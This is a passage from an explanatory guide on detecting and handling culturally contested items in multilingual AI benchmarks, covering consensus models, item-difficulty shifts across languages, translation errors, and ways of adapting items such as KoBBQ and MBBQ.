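The method also needs a fair number of items on one topic. With ten items, 80% observed agreement between two people has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and correcting for guessing raises it to 17. With 40 items, these fall to about 6 and 8. The 80 suspected items in the invented benchmark probably cover many topics, with only a few items on each, so the builder may have to write more items about hospitality to learn whether respondents share norms about it.

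However, it needs few people. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine respondents with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling each true-or-false question correctly at 99% confidence. An evenly divided item still requires a larger panel, because the calculation assumes that everyone shares one answer key, which is in doubt when an item is contested.

Finally, the method measures agreement, and a group can agree on a wrong answer. The question it got wrong in the student test was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, which most of the students mistakenly believed. On questions of value too, the estimated key reflects what the group believes rather than what is right.

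McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, offer a method that works on a single question and doesn't assume that the consensus is correct. Each person answers and also predicts how others will answer. For a question with two options, the simplest version picks the option that turns out more popular than people predicted. Suppose 80% of people would say "yes" if the true answer were yes, and 70% would say "yes" if it were no. If the truth is no, 70% say "yes", but people who know these rates but not the truth will predict about 75%. "No" therefore gets 30% of the answers instead of the predicted 25% or so, and the method correctly picks it.

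This method suits locally factual items, where a minority may know something that the majority doesn't. It helps less with the question about Mara's dinner, because it only works if there is a true answer that some people have better evidence about. People's predictions could still be informative there. If 55% advise finishing the food but nearly everyone predicts that 90% will advise it, people in X don't realise how divided they are.

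### Models that allow several keys

Later versions of consensus analysis drop the assumption of a single key. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describe a model for ratings in which the sample may hold one or more keys and each respondent answers from exactly one of them. The model estimates the keys and who belongs to which at the same time. A respondent's rating scatters around the value in their key with a standard deviation of

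item difficulty ÷ respondent's competence

so experts on easy items land close to it. The model also allows for people who favour one end of the scale or avoid its extremes, which would otherwise look like a difference of opinion.

Gürkan and Suchow propose an extension that infers the number of answer keys from people's answers instead of requiring it to be set in advance. It also uses numerical representations from neural networks of the things people judge to predict a group's answer to a question that none of its members has seen. The older method can't do this because it treats every question separately. Gürkan and Suchow tested their extension on judgments of risk, healthy food, leadership and humour, among others, and found that it generalised well to new items and worked even when each person had answered only a few questions.

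The method is useful for benchmarks because its groups needn't follow national borders. Its weakness is that it assigns each person only one answer key. A man who eats by his grandparents' rules at home and by his colleagues' at work would fit neither group well. A predicted answer to an unseen question is also a guess about the group, so a member should confirm it before it becomes part of a key.

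### Putting models in the respondents' place

Recruiting 60 people per culture is slow, but running the consensus test on language models' answers can't show whether models could replace them. Models are trained on much the same text, so their answers are not independent and could match perfectly on an answer key that no human group shares.

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had a model answer dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes as four people from each of 20 countries: a young, a middle-aged and an older adult, and an average citizen. They based these roles on the World Values Survey. The four passed the consensus test in every country, although they split on about one scenario in ten. But each panel was one model answering four times, so passing mainly shows that the model was consistent.

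The panels, combined with some further adjustments, brought six of seven models 10% to 24% closer to the preferences that real people in those countries had expressed, and the seventh, the smallest, 3% closer. These percentages don't show how close the models ended up to those preferences. A model with 14 billion parameters ended up closer to people than an unadjusted one with 70 billion. Several roles are therefore a better choice than one for anyone who does use a model to imitate a country.

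*Carefully Considering Culture* tested this by fitting separate consensus models to people and to language models. The human answers came from the World Values Survey in ten countries, five with high ethnic diversity, such as Malaysia and Peru, and five with low diversity, such as Japan and Greece. The questions covered 12 domains. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered as someone from each country would, under six different prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. The study then compared the two keys and the strength of the two consensuses, meaning the share of variation in agreement that the first eigenvalue accounts for. Five of the domains show the range of results:

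| Domain | Same answer in both keys, diverse countries | Same answer in both keys, less diverse countries | Models' consensus strength minus people's, diverse | Models' consensus strength minus people's, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |
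| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.22 |

Averaged over all 12 domains, the keys matched on 50% of questions in the diverse countries and 53% in the others, so the good results on religion and corruption are not enough to show that models could replace people. The keys matched no more often than average on ethical values and norms, the domain closest to the items that concern a benchmark builder. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but their answers mostly differed from people's. This is the worst combination for someone building a key, because the models' agreement would look like evidence for their answers.

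An exact match is harder to get on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one, so the domains aren't equally difficult. The corruption domain has only a few questions, so one answer changes its percentage a lot. Each model contributed six of the 60 sets of answers, and part of the models' high agreement probably comes from similarity between sets from the same model. Several of the models were small or already old, and the larger ones generally showed a stronger consensus.

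### Knowing a norm and knowing where it differs

Eriksson and colleagues used stronger models in their comparison of 90 societies and found a sharper pattern. They asked each of the four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society had given every scenario, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5. The ratings came from 25,422 respondents in all.

Within a society, the models' estimates distinguished behaviour people approve of from behaviour they don't, correlating with the real averages at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which language models estimated American everyday norms more accurately than most of the American participants did.

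Across societies within a single scenario, the correlation averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, and correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised it to no more than 0.40. A model can therefore be right that laughing at a funeral is worse than laughing at a party, but be poor at predicting in which of two countries people disapprove more of laughing at a funeral.

Accuracy varied by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, models will be least reliable on ordinary customs that people rarely write about, which may well include the one about Mara's last mouthfuls.

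Prompting in the local language helped somewhat. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and closed 22% to 69% of the gap between the estimated and real sizes of the differences between societies. But in another test with four societies, the added differences matched the real ones more closely for only two of the four models.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own answers.

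Some of the error may come from the survey, since most of its respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely changed its accuracy, so this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The difference between the two kinds of correlation matters to benchmark builders because a model can help confirm that a norm such as not shouting at a funeral is widespread, but it can't yet reliably find the items on which X and Y disagree, which are the ones that need respondents.

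### Whose ratings a model judge follows

Builders also use models to judge answers that have no fixed key. *Jury Duty* tested six models on 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half American in style and half Chinese. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered a question about each image with a rating from 1 to 5.

Annotators within each group tended to agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. But the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. The Americans rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese annotators rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. The models rated American images only 0.16 points higher, so their ratings resembled neither group's.

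The models' ratings were closer to the Chinese group's than to the American group's, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.37 points. Nearly all of this gap came from the Chinese images, where the average error was 0.94 against the Chinese ratings and 1.83 against the American ones. *Jury Duty* attributes much of the gap to how rarely the models gave low marks, since only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. The Chinese group often gave higher ratings than the American group on the disputed images, so avoiding low marks brought the models closer to the Chinese ratings. With a different selection of items, the same tendency could have brought them closer to the American ratings.

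Telling a model to rate as an American or a Chinese person reduced its error from 1.09 to 0.81 when the role matched the culture of the image. But on Chinese images, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese ratings even when told to rate as an American. Showing the models five rated examples first didn't restore the low ratings, and it moved their ratings slightly further from the American group's, even when the examples came from American annotators.

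With the best choice of model and prompt, model ratings were closer to each human group's ratings than the other group's were. The error was 0.59 points against Americans on American images, 0.68 against Chinese annotators on Chinese images, and 1.26 on the hardest combination, American ratings of Chinese images. The two human groups differed by 1.38 points on the American images and 2.16 on the Chinese ones. A well-chosen model might therefore be a better stand-in for Americans than a panel of Chinese annotators. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the best prompt was chosen after the human ratings were known.

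A builder without those ratings wouldn't know which prompt to choose. *Jury Duty* recommends measuring a judge's agreement with each group separately, never with the two pooled together. That requires at least a small panel of people from every culture whose answers the model is supposed to predict.

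## Comparing question difficulty across languages

Many benchmarks already exist in several languages, and dozens of models have answered each version. Benchmark builders can search those results for suspicious questions before paying any respondents. If a question is about as hard as the others in English but much harder than the others in Swahili, something about it probably changed in translation.

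In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder or easier for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from "impact", which is a difference in results between groups. Suppose 400 students take a test in English and 400 take it in Swahili. On one item, 70% of the English group and 50% of the Swahili group answer correctly. But 300 of the English group have high overall scores, compared with 100 of the Swahili group. In both languages, 80% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers get the item right. The 20-point gap is therefore all impact, and the item shows no DIF.

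Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied a method from medical statistics to this problem. It divides test-takers into levels by overall score and compares the groups within each level. If R is the reference group (here the English one), F is the other group and n is the number of people at a level,

α = sum of (R right × F wrong ÷ n) ÷ sum of (F right × R wrong ÷ n)

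with both sums running over the levels. An α of 1 means no DIF, and an α of 2 means that the English group has twice the odds of a right answer at the same overall score. Test companies usually report D = −2.35 × ln α, which is −1.6 when α is 2. As Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, explain, a D between −1 and 1 counts as negligible, and a D beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as large if it is also significantly beyond 1.

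### Putting two languages on one scale

Another approach gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. In the one-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If translation makes the item 1.5 units harder, that chance falls to 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.5), or 18%. For a stronger test-taker, the same change lowers the chance from 90% to 67%.

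Researchers estimate question difficulty separately in each language, so the scales have no common zero. If every question comes out 0.8 units harder in Swahili, the translations may all be harder, or the models may be weaker in Swahili. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone.

Researchers get around this with anchor items, whose difficulty relative to the other items barely changes between languages. They treat the anchors' average shift as the effect of the language and subtract it:

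Δb = (b in Swahili − b in English) − average of the same difference over the anchors

An item that is 2.3 units harder in Swahili, when the anchors are 0.8 units harder, has a Δb of 1.5.

The next step is to check whether Δb could be due to chance. If 100 independent models each have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly in each language, the standard error of the shift is about 0.28, so a shift of 1.5 is very unlikely to be noise. If the chance is 95%, the standard error rises to about 0.65, so even a fairly large shift on an easy item can be hard to distinguish from noise. Testing hundreds of items also produces false alarms, and researchers usually adjust the threshold so that only about 5% of flagged items are expected to be false alarms.

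If most of the anchor questions depend on cultural norms and all of them shift in difficulty together, subtracting that shift removes the difference the builder is looking for. A builder who has already sorted the questions should choose anchors from those labeled logic or general fact, after checking their translations.

### How many items get flagged

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied this test to about 100 models and 11 languages. It used MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems translated from English into ten languages, and 400 items from Global MMLU in seven languages. On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items showed significant DIF relative to English. The average shift was 1.14 units on the maths items and 1.50 on Global MMLU.

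These shifts are very large by the standards of school tests. In the one-parameter model, Δb corresponds to ln α, so the threshold for large DIF is 1.5 ÷ 2.35, or 0.64 units. Maeda and Lu found large DIF between girls and boys in only about 1.2% of the American school test items they studied.

The percentages exclude the anchors, the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings. Dhar and colleagues tested 187 of the 250 maths items, so 48.3% is about 90 items, or 36% of the whole set. Swahili also raises the Global MMLU average, because 69% of its items were flagged, compared with 21% to 27% in the other five languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might produce fewer flags.

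Grade-school maths items rarely depend on value judgments, yet they were flagged more often than the Global MMLU items. Within Global MMLU, Dhar and colleagues likewise flagged 45.1% of items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) but only 23.5% in the humanities. Global MMLU's annotators had labeled 2% of the STEM items and 68% of the humanities items culturally sensitive. If cultural content were the main cause of the flags, humanities items should have been flagged more often.

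Part of the difference may be statistical, since it is harder to detect a shift on an item that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. Dhar and colleagues also found that rankings of items by difficulty agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, and they suggest that translation affects reasoning items less. This is compatible with the high flag rate, because an item can become much harder without moving far in the ranking if the items in its subject differ widely in difficulty.

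A builder who relied on flags alone could waste a lot of effort. Suppose the 80 contested items in the hypothetical 1,000-item benchmark are flagged at the same 31.8% rate as the rest. The test would flag about 318 items, including only 25 of the 80 contested ones, which is about as many as a builder would find by reading 318 items chosen at random.

### Translation errors that look like cultural differences

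GPT-5 seemed much worse at maths in French than in English, scoring 80.0% on MGSM in French and 97.6% in English. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced most of this gap to the test. The scoring program used English number formatting, so it read the French "2.000" as 2 instead of two thousand. Correcting this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points.

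Some of the faulty questions changed meaning in translation. One German version dropped the word "not", so it asked how many girls *were* in the girl scouts. Dhar and colleagues cite the original release of MGSM, so errors like these probably caused some of their flags.

Peter and colleagues found many errors by retranslating questions that most strong models had answered incorrectly. But an error can go unnoticed if models infer the question's intended meaning. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", and most models still gave the expected answer.

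Errors also affect the translated MMLU. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of three benchmarks into European languages. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer an item correctly if its translation contained an error, after accounting for whether they had solved the English version. In one French MMLU item, "Wrong" was translated as "Faux" ("false"), which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. Moral Scenarios uses "Wrong" in its answer options, so someone who saw only the French scores could easily mistake such an error for a French moral opinion.

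### Looking at the wrong options

Accuracy doesn't show which wrong option a model picked, but knowing this can help explain why an item was flagged. The table covers three invented items, each with A as the keyed answer. For each item, 60 models chose A in English, and the table shows what they chose in the language of culture Y.

| Item | A (key) | B | C | D | Share of wrong answers on the most popular wrong option |
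|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long word problem | 24 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 42% |
| Vacant apartments | 6 | 3 | 48 | 3 | 89% |
| Mara's dinner | 20 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 90% |

The wrong answers to the word problem are spread across the three wrong options. If 36 models guessed at random among those options, the most popular one would get about 41% of the guesses on average. These models may therefore be guessing because they don't understand the language well enough.

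The second item is based on a real translation error. According to *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), the Chinese version of one maths problem stated that every apartment was vacant, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. If option C is 500, the models that chose it are answering the translated question correctly. In the question about Mara's dinner, they may be applying a norm that guests should leave a little food.

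The last two rows look almost the same. When answers converge on one option, guessing is unlikely, but only someone who reads both languages can tell whether the cause is a mistranslation or a different norm.

In *ADAGE* (2026), Haj Ahmed and Grissom measured whether models converge on the same wrong answers. They wrote questions about Arabic, Amharic and Japanese proverbs instead of translating an English test. They report that the most popular wrong option received an average of 65% of the wrong answers in Arabic, 62% in Japanese and 53% in Amharic. An even spread would give each wrong option 33%, so they conclude that the models converge in all three languages.

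That baseline is too low because a few random guesses rarely split evenly among the options. About ten of the 14 models got a typical Amharic item wrong. With ten random guesses among three options, the most popular option gets 49% on average, so the Amharic figure of 53% is weak evidence of convergence. The chance figure is about 54% for the six models wrong on a typical Arabic item, and 59% for four models, which is close to the Japanese average. Only the Arabic result is clearly above chance.

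The kinds of wrong answers the models chose also differed between languages. In Amharic, they chose unrelated proverbs about as often as wrong answers designed to be tempting, which Haj Ahmed and Grissom attribute to the models' weak Amharic. In Arabic, they chose the tempting ones more often, and the difference was larger for a more capable model.

A better measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time, regardless of how many models were tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 60% among 71 models answering MMLU questions, with more accurate models agreeing more. The useful comparison is therefore between agreement in Y's language and agreement on the same items in English, because 60% is normal even without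 a change of language.

Models also converge on the same answers to questions unrelated to norms. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions. Sometimes the answer key is at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. Six of the seven had an incorrect key or more than one correct option.

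### Further checks on convergence

Models can also agree because they prefer the same answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that letter preference was the largest pattern in 24 models' errors beyond overall skill, although this result depended on one very small model. Rotating the options shows whether models are choosing the content or the letter.

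The builder should also check whether a model makes the same mistake in English. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, define a measure for this:

negative transfer = items with the same wrong answer in both languages ÷ items wrong in the first language

If a model gets 50 Swahili items wrong and gives the same wrong answer to 20 of them in English, its negative transfer from Swahili to English is 0.4. Those 20 errors probably don't come from the translation. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) argues that a repeated wrong answer is even better evidence of a shared understanding across languages than a repeated right one, because a model is less likely to have learned the same error separately in each. The most useful cases for finding contested items are those where models choose the answer key's option in English but agree on a different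 one in the other language.

Even then, the cause may be a small difference in wording. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of social bias tests, controlled for this by rewording items within the same language as well as translating them. If rewording Mara's item in Y's language changes the models' answers as much as translating it did, there is little reason to suspect that a norm is the cause.

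Builders who write native items can make wrong answers more informative by labeling each wrong option with the type of misunderstanding behind it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) does this. Of its 888 wrong options, 292 apply Western assumptions such as individualism, and 174 replace Igbo practices with Yoruba or Hausa ones. A model that keeps choosing the Western options may be applying the wrong culture's assumptions rather than misreading the question.

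None of these studies compared the models' wrong options with the options that people in each culture preferred, so it is unknown how often convergence reveals a real difference in norms.

### When a flag reflects a skill the test should measure

An item can show differential item functioning (DIF) even if its translation is sound, its answer key is correct and it involves no disputed norm. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and maths items that American schoolchildren had answered. They trained language models to predict from an item's text which group DIF would favour, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction.

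Many of the influential words came from the content the tests were meant to cover. Words such as "summarize" and "narrator" were associated with items that favoured girls. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score, so writing items show DIF even if they are fair. Removing these items would make the test worse at measuring English.

The word lists are only a rough guide. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared, and some of the influential words, such as "a" and "two", seem meaningless. The students also took items designed to avoid bias, so a less carefully written test might contain more unfair ones. Still, if logic puzzles are unusually hard in one language, a benchmark builder should consider whether the tested models are worse at logic in that language before removing the puzzles.

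### Why models can't show that people disagree

A school study of differential item functioning (DIF) compares different people, such as English and French speakers, while Dhar and colleagues compared the same models in different languages. The questions they flagged show that the models' performance changed with the language, but not that speakers of those languages disagree.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) shows that a model's answers in a language may have little to do with the views of its speakers. Eight models answered questions from Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. If the models' answers represented the speakers of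 each language, GPT-5.4's would imply that Switzerland's language groups nearly always agree, and Mistral's that they often disagree.

Comparing models' answers across languages can also miss a real disagreement. Suppose 80% of models advise Mara to finish her food in both English and Y's language, but 70% of people in Y would leave a little. The item is equally difficult for the models in both languages, so it isn't flagged, even though most people in Y disagree with the answer key. This could easily happen if models apply American norms in every language.

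DIF can reveal such a disagreement when the test-takers are people. If people in Y match people in X on the other items but choose B for Mara, the item will be much harder for them under X's key. But Maeda and Lu note that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of people per group for each item. The panels of 30 described earlier are too small for DIF analysis, though large enough to show a strong preference for one option.

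### Combining flags with human review

School testers have long combined statistics with human judgment. In *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999) flagged items on a test for English- and French-speaking sixth-graders using three statistical methods, then studied the flagged items for possible causes. Benchmark builders can do the same with models, as long as people also review every suspected item that the statistics don't flag.

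1. Sort all the items by reading them, as described earlier, and put every norm item on the list for respondents, whatever the models do.
2. Run the models in both languages with the options rotated, and check that the scoring program reads their answers correctly.
3. Choose anchors from logic and general-fact items with sound translations, then test the remaining items for DIF.
4. For each flagged item, look at the wrong options chosen by models that matched the key in English. Scattered answers suggest weak language skill, especially if the same models do badly throughout that language.
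5. Have someone who reads both languages compare the two versions and check the key. They should also read a sample of scattered and unflagged items, since some translation errors confuse models and others go unnoticed. Test any corrected item again.
6. If the translation and key are sound, sort the item again. A difference in skill or local knowledge may explain the flag, but if the answer depends on a norm that the first reader missed, add the item to the respondents' list.
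7. Ask people from each culture about the items on that list, without showing them the key or the models' answers.

If time is short, the benchmark builder should cut back on the statistical test before cutting back on the reading or the respondents. The test is most useful for finding bad translations, which can affect any item, and it may never flag a contested item.

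## Removing, adapting or replacing a question in translation

After reading the items, asking respondents and checking translations, the builder has a list of items whose answers vary from place to place. For a multilingual benchmark, the builder can drop such an item from every version or only from those where the original answer doesn't hold. The builder can also change the item's details to suit each place, keep its text but give each culture its own answer key, or have speakers of each language write a replacement in that language.

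| Treatment | Comparability between languages | Coverage | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everywhere | Full, because every version has the same items | Smallest, because one language can remove an item for all | Very little |
| Drop in some languages | Full on the items that all versions share | Whatever works in each place | Very little |
| Change details | Approximate, if the changed item is equally hard | The same topics in local settings | An editor for each language |
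| Local key | Same wording, but a different task | Keeps the disputed norm | A panel for each culture |
| Native item | None item by item | Can include customs that no translated item mentions | Writers and checkers for each language |

Dropping an item from every language when it is unsuitable in one removes more of the benchmark as the number of languages grows. If 8% of the items are unsuitable in each language, independently of the others, then k languages share 0.92ᵏ of the original benchmark. Ten languages would share 43% of it, and the 42 languages in Global MMLU would share 3%. If the same items were unsuitable in every language, 92% would remain, and real benchmarks fall somewhere between these two cases.

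Dropping items in only some languages keeps more of the benchmark but makes comparing total scores across languages slightly misleading. Model 1 in the earlier example scored 85.4% with X's key. If the builder drops the 80 contested items in Y's language and the model does equally well on the rest, it scores 85.0% there. The gap comes entirely from the difference in items. The builder can avoid this by also publishing a score for the shared items.

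When an item in PISA 2022, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, didn't fit the common scale in some country or language, the testers could keep the item and give it a separate difficulty value for that group. They discarded the group's answers to the item only in rare cases. A separate difficulty value works when an item is harder in one place, but not when the keyed answer is wrong there, because the adjusted score would still reward the wrong answer.

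### How Korean researchers sorted an American benchmark

Builders of bias tests faced these choices early, because stereotypes differ between countries. BBQ, an English benchmark with 325 question templates, tests whether models rely on stereotypes, most of them American. In one template, a grandfather and his grandson try to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. Half of the versions don't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other half add a sentence that gives the answer, which may go against the stereotype.

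*KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapts BBQ for South Korea. Four of the researchers, all native Koreans, sorted BBQ's templates into three classes, and the team then wrote new templates.

| Class | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 48 | Americans are obsessed with guns |
| Target group changed | 42 | Illegal immigration, which BBQ links to Hispanic people and Koreans link to other groups |
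| Simply transferred | 107 | The grandfather and the taxi app, with Walmart and Uber replaced by the Korean E-Mart and Kakao Taxi |
| Newly written | 119 | People from Chungcheong province are slow |

The last three classes make up the 268 templates of the finished benchmark. (The first three don't add up to 325, partly because the team left out templates that use proper names and partly because some templates failed a later survey.)

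For the survey, 100 Koreans, balanced by age and gender, answered each question. If a template's target group was uncertain, respondents ticked every group that the stereotype fits "in the common perception of Korean society". A group became a target if it received at least twice the votes it would get from an even split. The contrasting group in the question could have at most half the votes of an even split. For example, 300 votes split evenly over ten options would give each 30, so a target would need at least 60 votes and a contrasting group could have at most 15.

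If the groups were already fixed, respondents either chose one or said that no stereotype exists. Jin and colleagues kept a stereotype only if more than two-thirds of the respondents who saw one chose the expected group. They also removed any stereotype that more than half of respondents said did not exist, and any template for which fewer than half answered the reading-comprehension question correctly.

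The category counts add up to 334 templates before the survey, so these checks removed 66, or about one in five, even though Korean researchers had selected or written all of them. Templates on political orientation fell from 28 to 11. A benchmark builder should therefore expect respondents to disagree with some of the experts' sorting. The survey took 11 days and cost 4.2 million won (about $3,300 at the paper's exchange rate), and the translator cost another 2.5 million won (about $2,000). GPT-4 was not a usable substitute for the survey, since its choice of target groups exactly matched the respondents' for only 23.8% of the templates with changed targets.

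Even the simply transferred templates needed careful translation. When the text contained the answer, GPT-4 got 94.9% of these questions right in the hand-adapted version but 86.2% in a machine translation of BBQ. Machine translation has improved since 2023, so the gap may be smaller now.

After a contested question about what someone should do is adapted, respondents have to confirm the answer key again, because changing a detail can make a different norm apply. BBQ doesn't need this extra step because its correct answers follow from the text or are "unknown", so changing the target group never makes the key wrong.

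Later projects reused this sorting. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) sorts BBQ's templates on gender and sexual orientation into the same three classes for the Philippines. A Bengali version of BBQ already existed, but it focuses on India, so *BanglaBBQ* (2026) combines adapted and new templates for Bangladesh. The builder should therefore decide how to treat a question for each place, since two places that share a language may need different treatments.

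### Keeping only what every language shares

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) made the opposite choice from the Korean team in *MBBQ*. They wanted to compare a model's bias across English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, so they needed stereotypes that are common among speakers of all four languages.

They first excluded race, religion and nationality, where stereotypes differ most, which removed 150 of BBQ's 325 templates. They also excluded templates with proper names. Native speakers then judged the rest. Dutch speakers kept 146 templates, Spanish speakers 143 and Turkish speakers 99, and 98 were common to all three. Dutch and Spanish speakers kept all 25 templates on sexual orientation, but Turkish speakers kept only six, so the English, Dutch and Spanish versions also have only six.

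In exchange, the researchers could compare languages directly. They made a control version that replaces the social groups with first names, to check whether a model understands the questions less well in some languages. When bias scores differed significantly, models were generally most biased in Spanish and least biased in English or Turkish. Stereotypes unknown to Spanish speakers are unlikely to explain this difference, because the researchers had removed templates that relied on them. But they used native speakers' judgements rather than a large survey, and the Korean results suggest that a survey might have led them to remove more.

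The models in both studies are out of date, but the procedures still apply. The Korean procedure suits a builder who wants a good test for one country, while Neplenbroek and colleagues' procedure suits one who wants to compare languages and can accept losing 70% of the items.

### Changing the details of a moral question

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, adapted moral dilemmas to new cultures without removing the conflict of values. They started from CLASH, which has 345 long situations in English. In one, an American fire chief lets off-duty firefighters keep the wood from trees they cut down, and an ethics commission reprimands him. The question is whether punishing him is acceptable from the viewpoint of a character described as valuing strict public ethics, forgiveness of honest mistakes, or both.

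A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the situations for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers. Its instructions were to replace names, institutions and implausible events but to preserve the values involved in the decision. For example, Amazon could become Naver or Kakao, two Korean technology companies. Native speakers then revised each situation with a checklist that included these points:

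- Could this situation occur in your culture, and does the characters' behaviour make sense there?
- Do the food, institutions, gestures, idioms and units fit?
- If the text names a well-known person or organisation, is what it says about them true?
- Do the reasons for and against the action still match the original ones?

Lee and colleagues also translated the results back into English to find details that were still American. They do not report agreement between editors, because one editor may choose Naver and another Kakao without either being wrong. That is a good reason not to count matching replacements, but they could still have asked two readers whether the original and adapted versions involve the same conflict of values, and reported how often the readers agreed.

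The translations omit some situations. The Malay version has 330, the Spanish 319, the Korean 317, the Hindi 277 and the Chinese 264. The omissions across these five versions total 218, so the number of situations present in all six languages is between 127, if no two versions omit the same one, and 264. A fair comparison between languages should use only the situations that all six share.

The answer key can remain correct after this kind of adaptation because the question states the character's values. Mara's item states no values, so an editor who changes its details can't assume that the key is still correct. The study is also limited because it treats everyone who speaks a language as part of one culture. An editor from Madrid and one from Lima might adapt the same situation differently.

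Adapting small cultural details takes a lot of work even when no norm is involved. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) examined 1,319 grade-school maths problems and found culture-dependent details in 1,198 of them. Two annotators checked GPT-4o's lists of these details for 130 problems and judged them complete for only 73.8% and 79.2% of the problems, respectively. A single missed detail can spoil a problem, for example if the price is in rupees and the change in dollars. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) raises the concern that a model may keep choosing the same few names, foods and customs, which would give the adapted set less variety than the original.

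### Native items alongside translated ones

*Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday commonsense, combines native and translated items. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries contributed. The native part has 100 two-option items in each of 136 language varieties. The translated part has 103 "culturally agnostic" four-option items in 131 varieties.

The organisers marked 59.9% of the native items as culturally specific. An item needed to meet at least one of three criteria:

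1. It uses words that don't translate well into English, such as the name of a local dish or brand.
2. It describes particular holidays, folklore, traditions or sayings.
3. Its correct solution likely varies by region, for example because of local norms, laws or customs.

Only the third criterion concerns the answer. A question about how to keep a local soup hot meets the first, but the physics is the same everywhere. The organisers acknowledge that the correct answer to many marked items is clear without the cultural knowledge. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) score items on how much the answer depends on such knowledge in *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts*. An item about storing Korean sesame oil gets a 1, because general knowledge of how oil behaves in the cold is enough. An item about ondol, the traditional underfloor heating, gets a 2, because the answer depends on knowing how it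 works.

The organisers chose culturally specific items first when they selected 100 per language, so the 59.9% is also not an estimate of how much everyday reasoning depends on culture. Such items made up 40.8% of all those that contributors submitted and the organisers kept. Their final share ranges from 3% in Canadian French to 100% in Yoruba.

Contributors had to write one unambiguously correct and one unambiguously incorrect solution, and the answer had to be one that an average native speaker would likely know. Accuracy makes sense only under this rule, because if both solutions were defensible, a model would gain or lose a point for a preference. With 100 items per language, each such item would change the score by one percentage point. The rule still allows items about norms, as long as people in that place agree on the answer. A native item can therefore be fair even if its answer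 would be different in another country.

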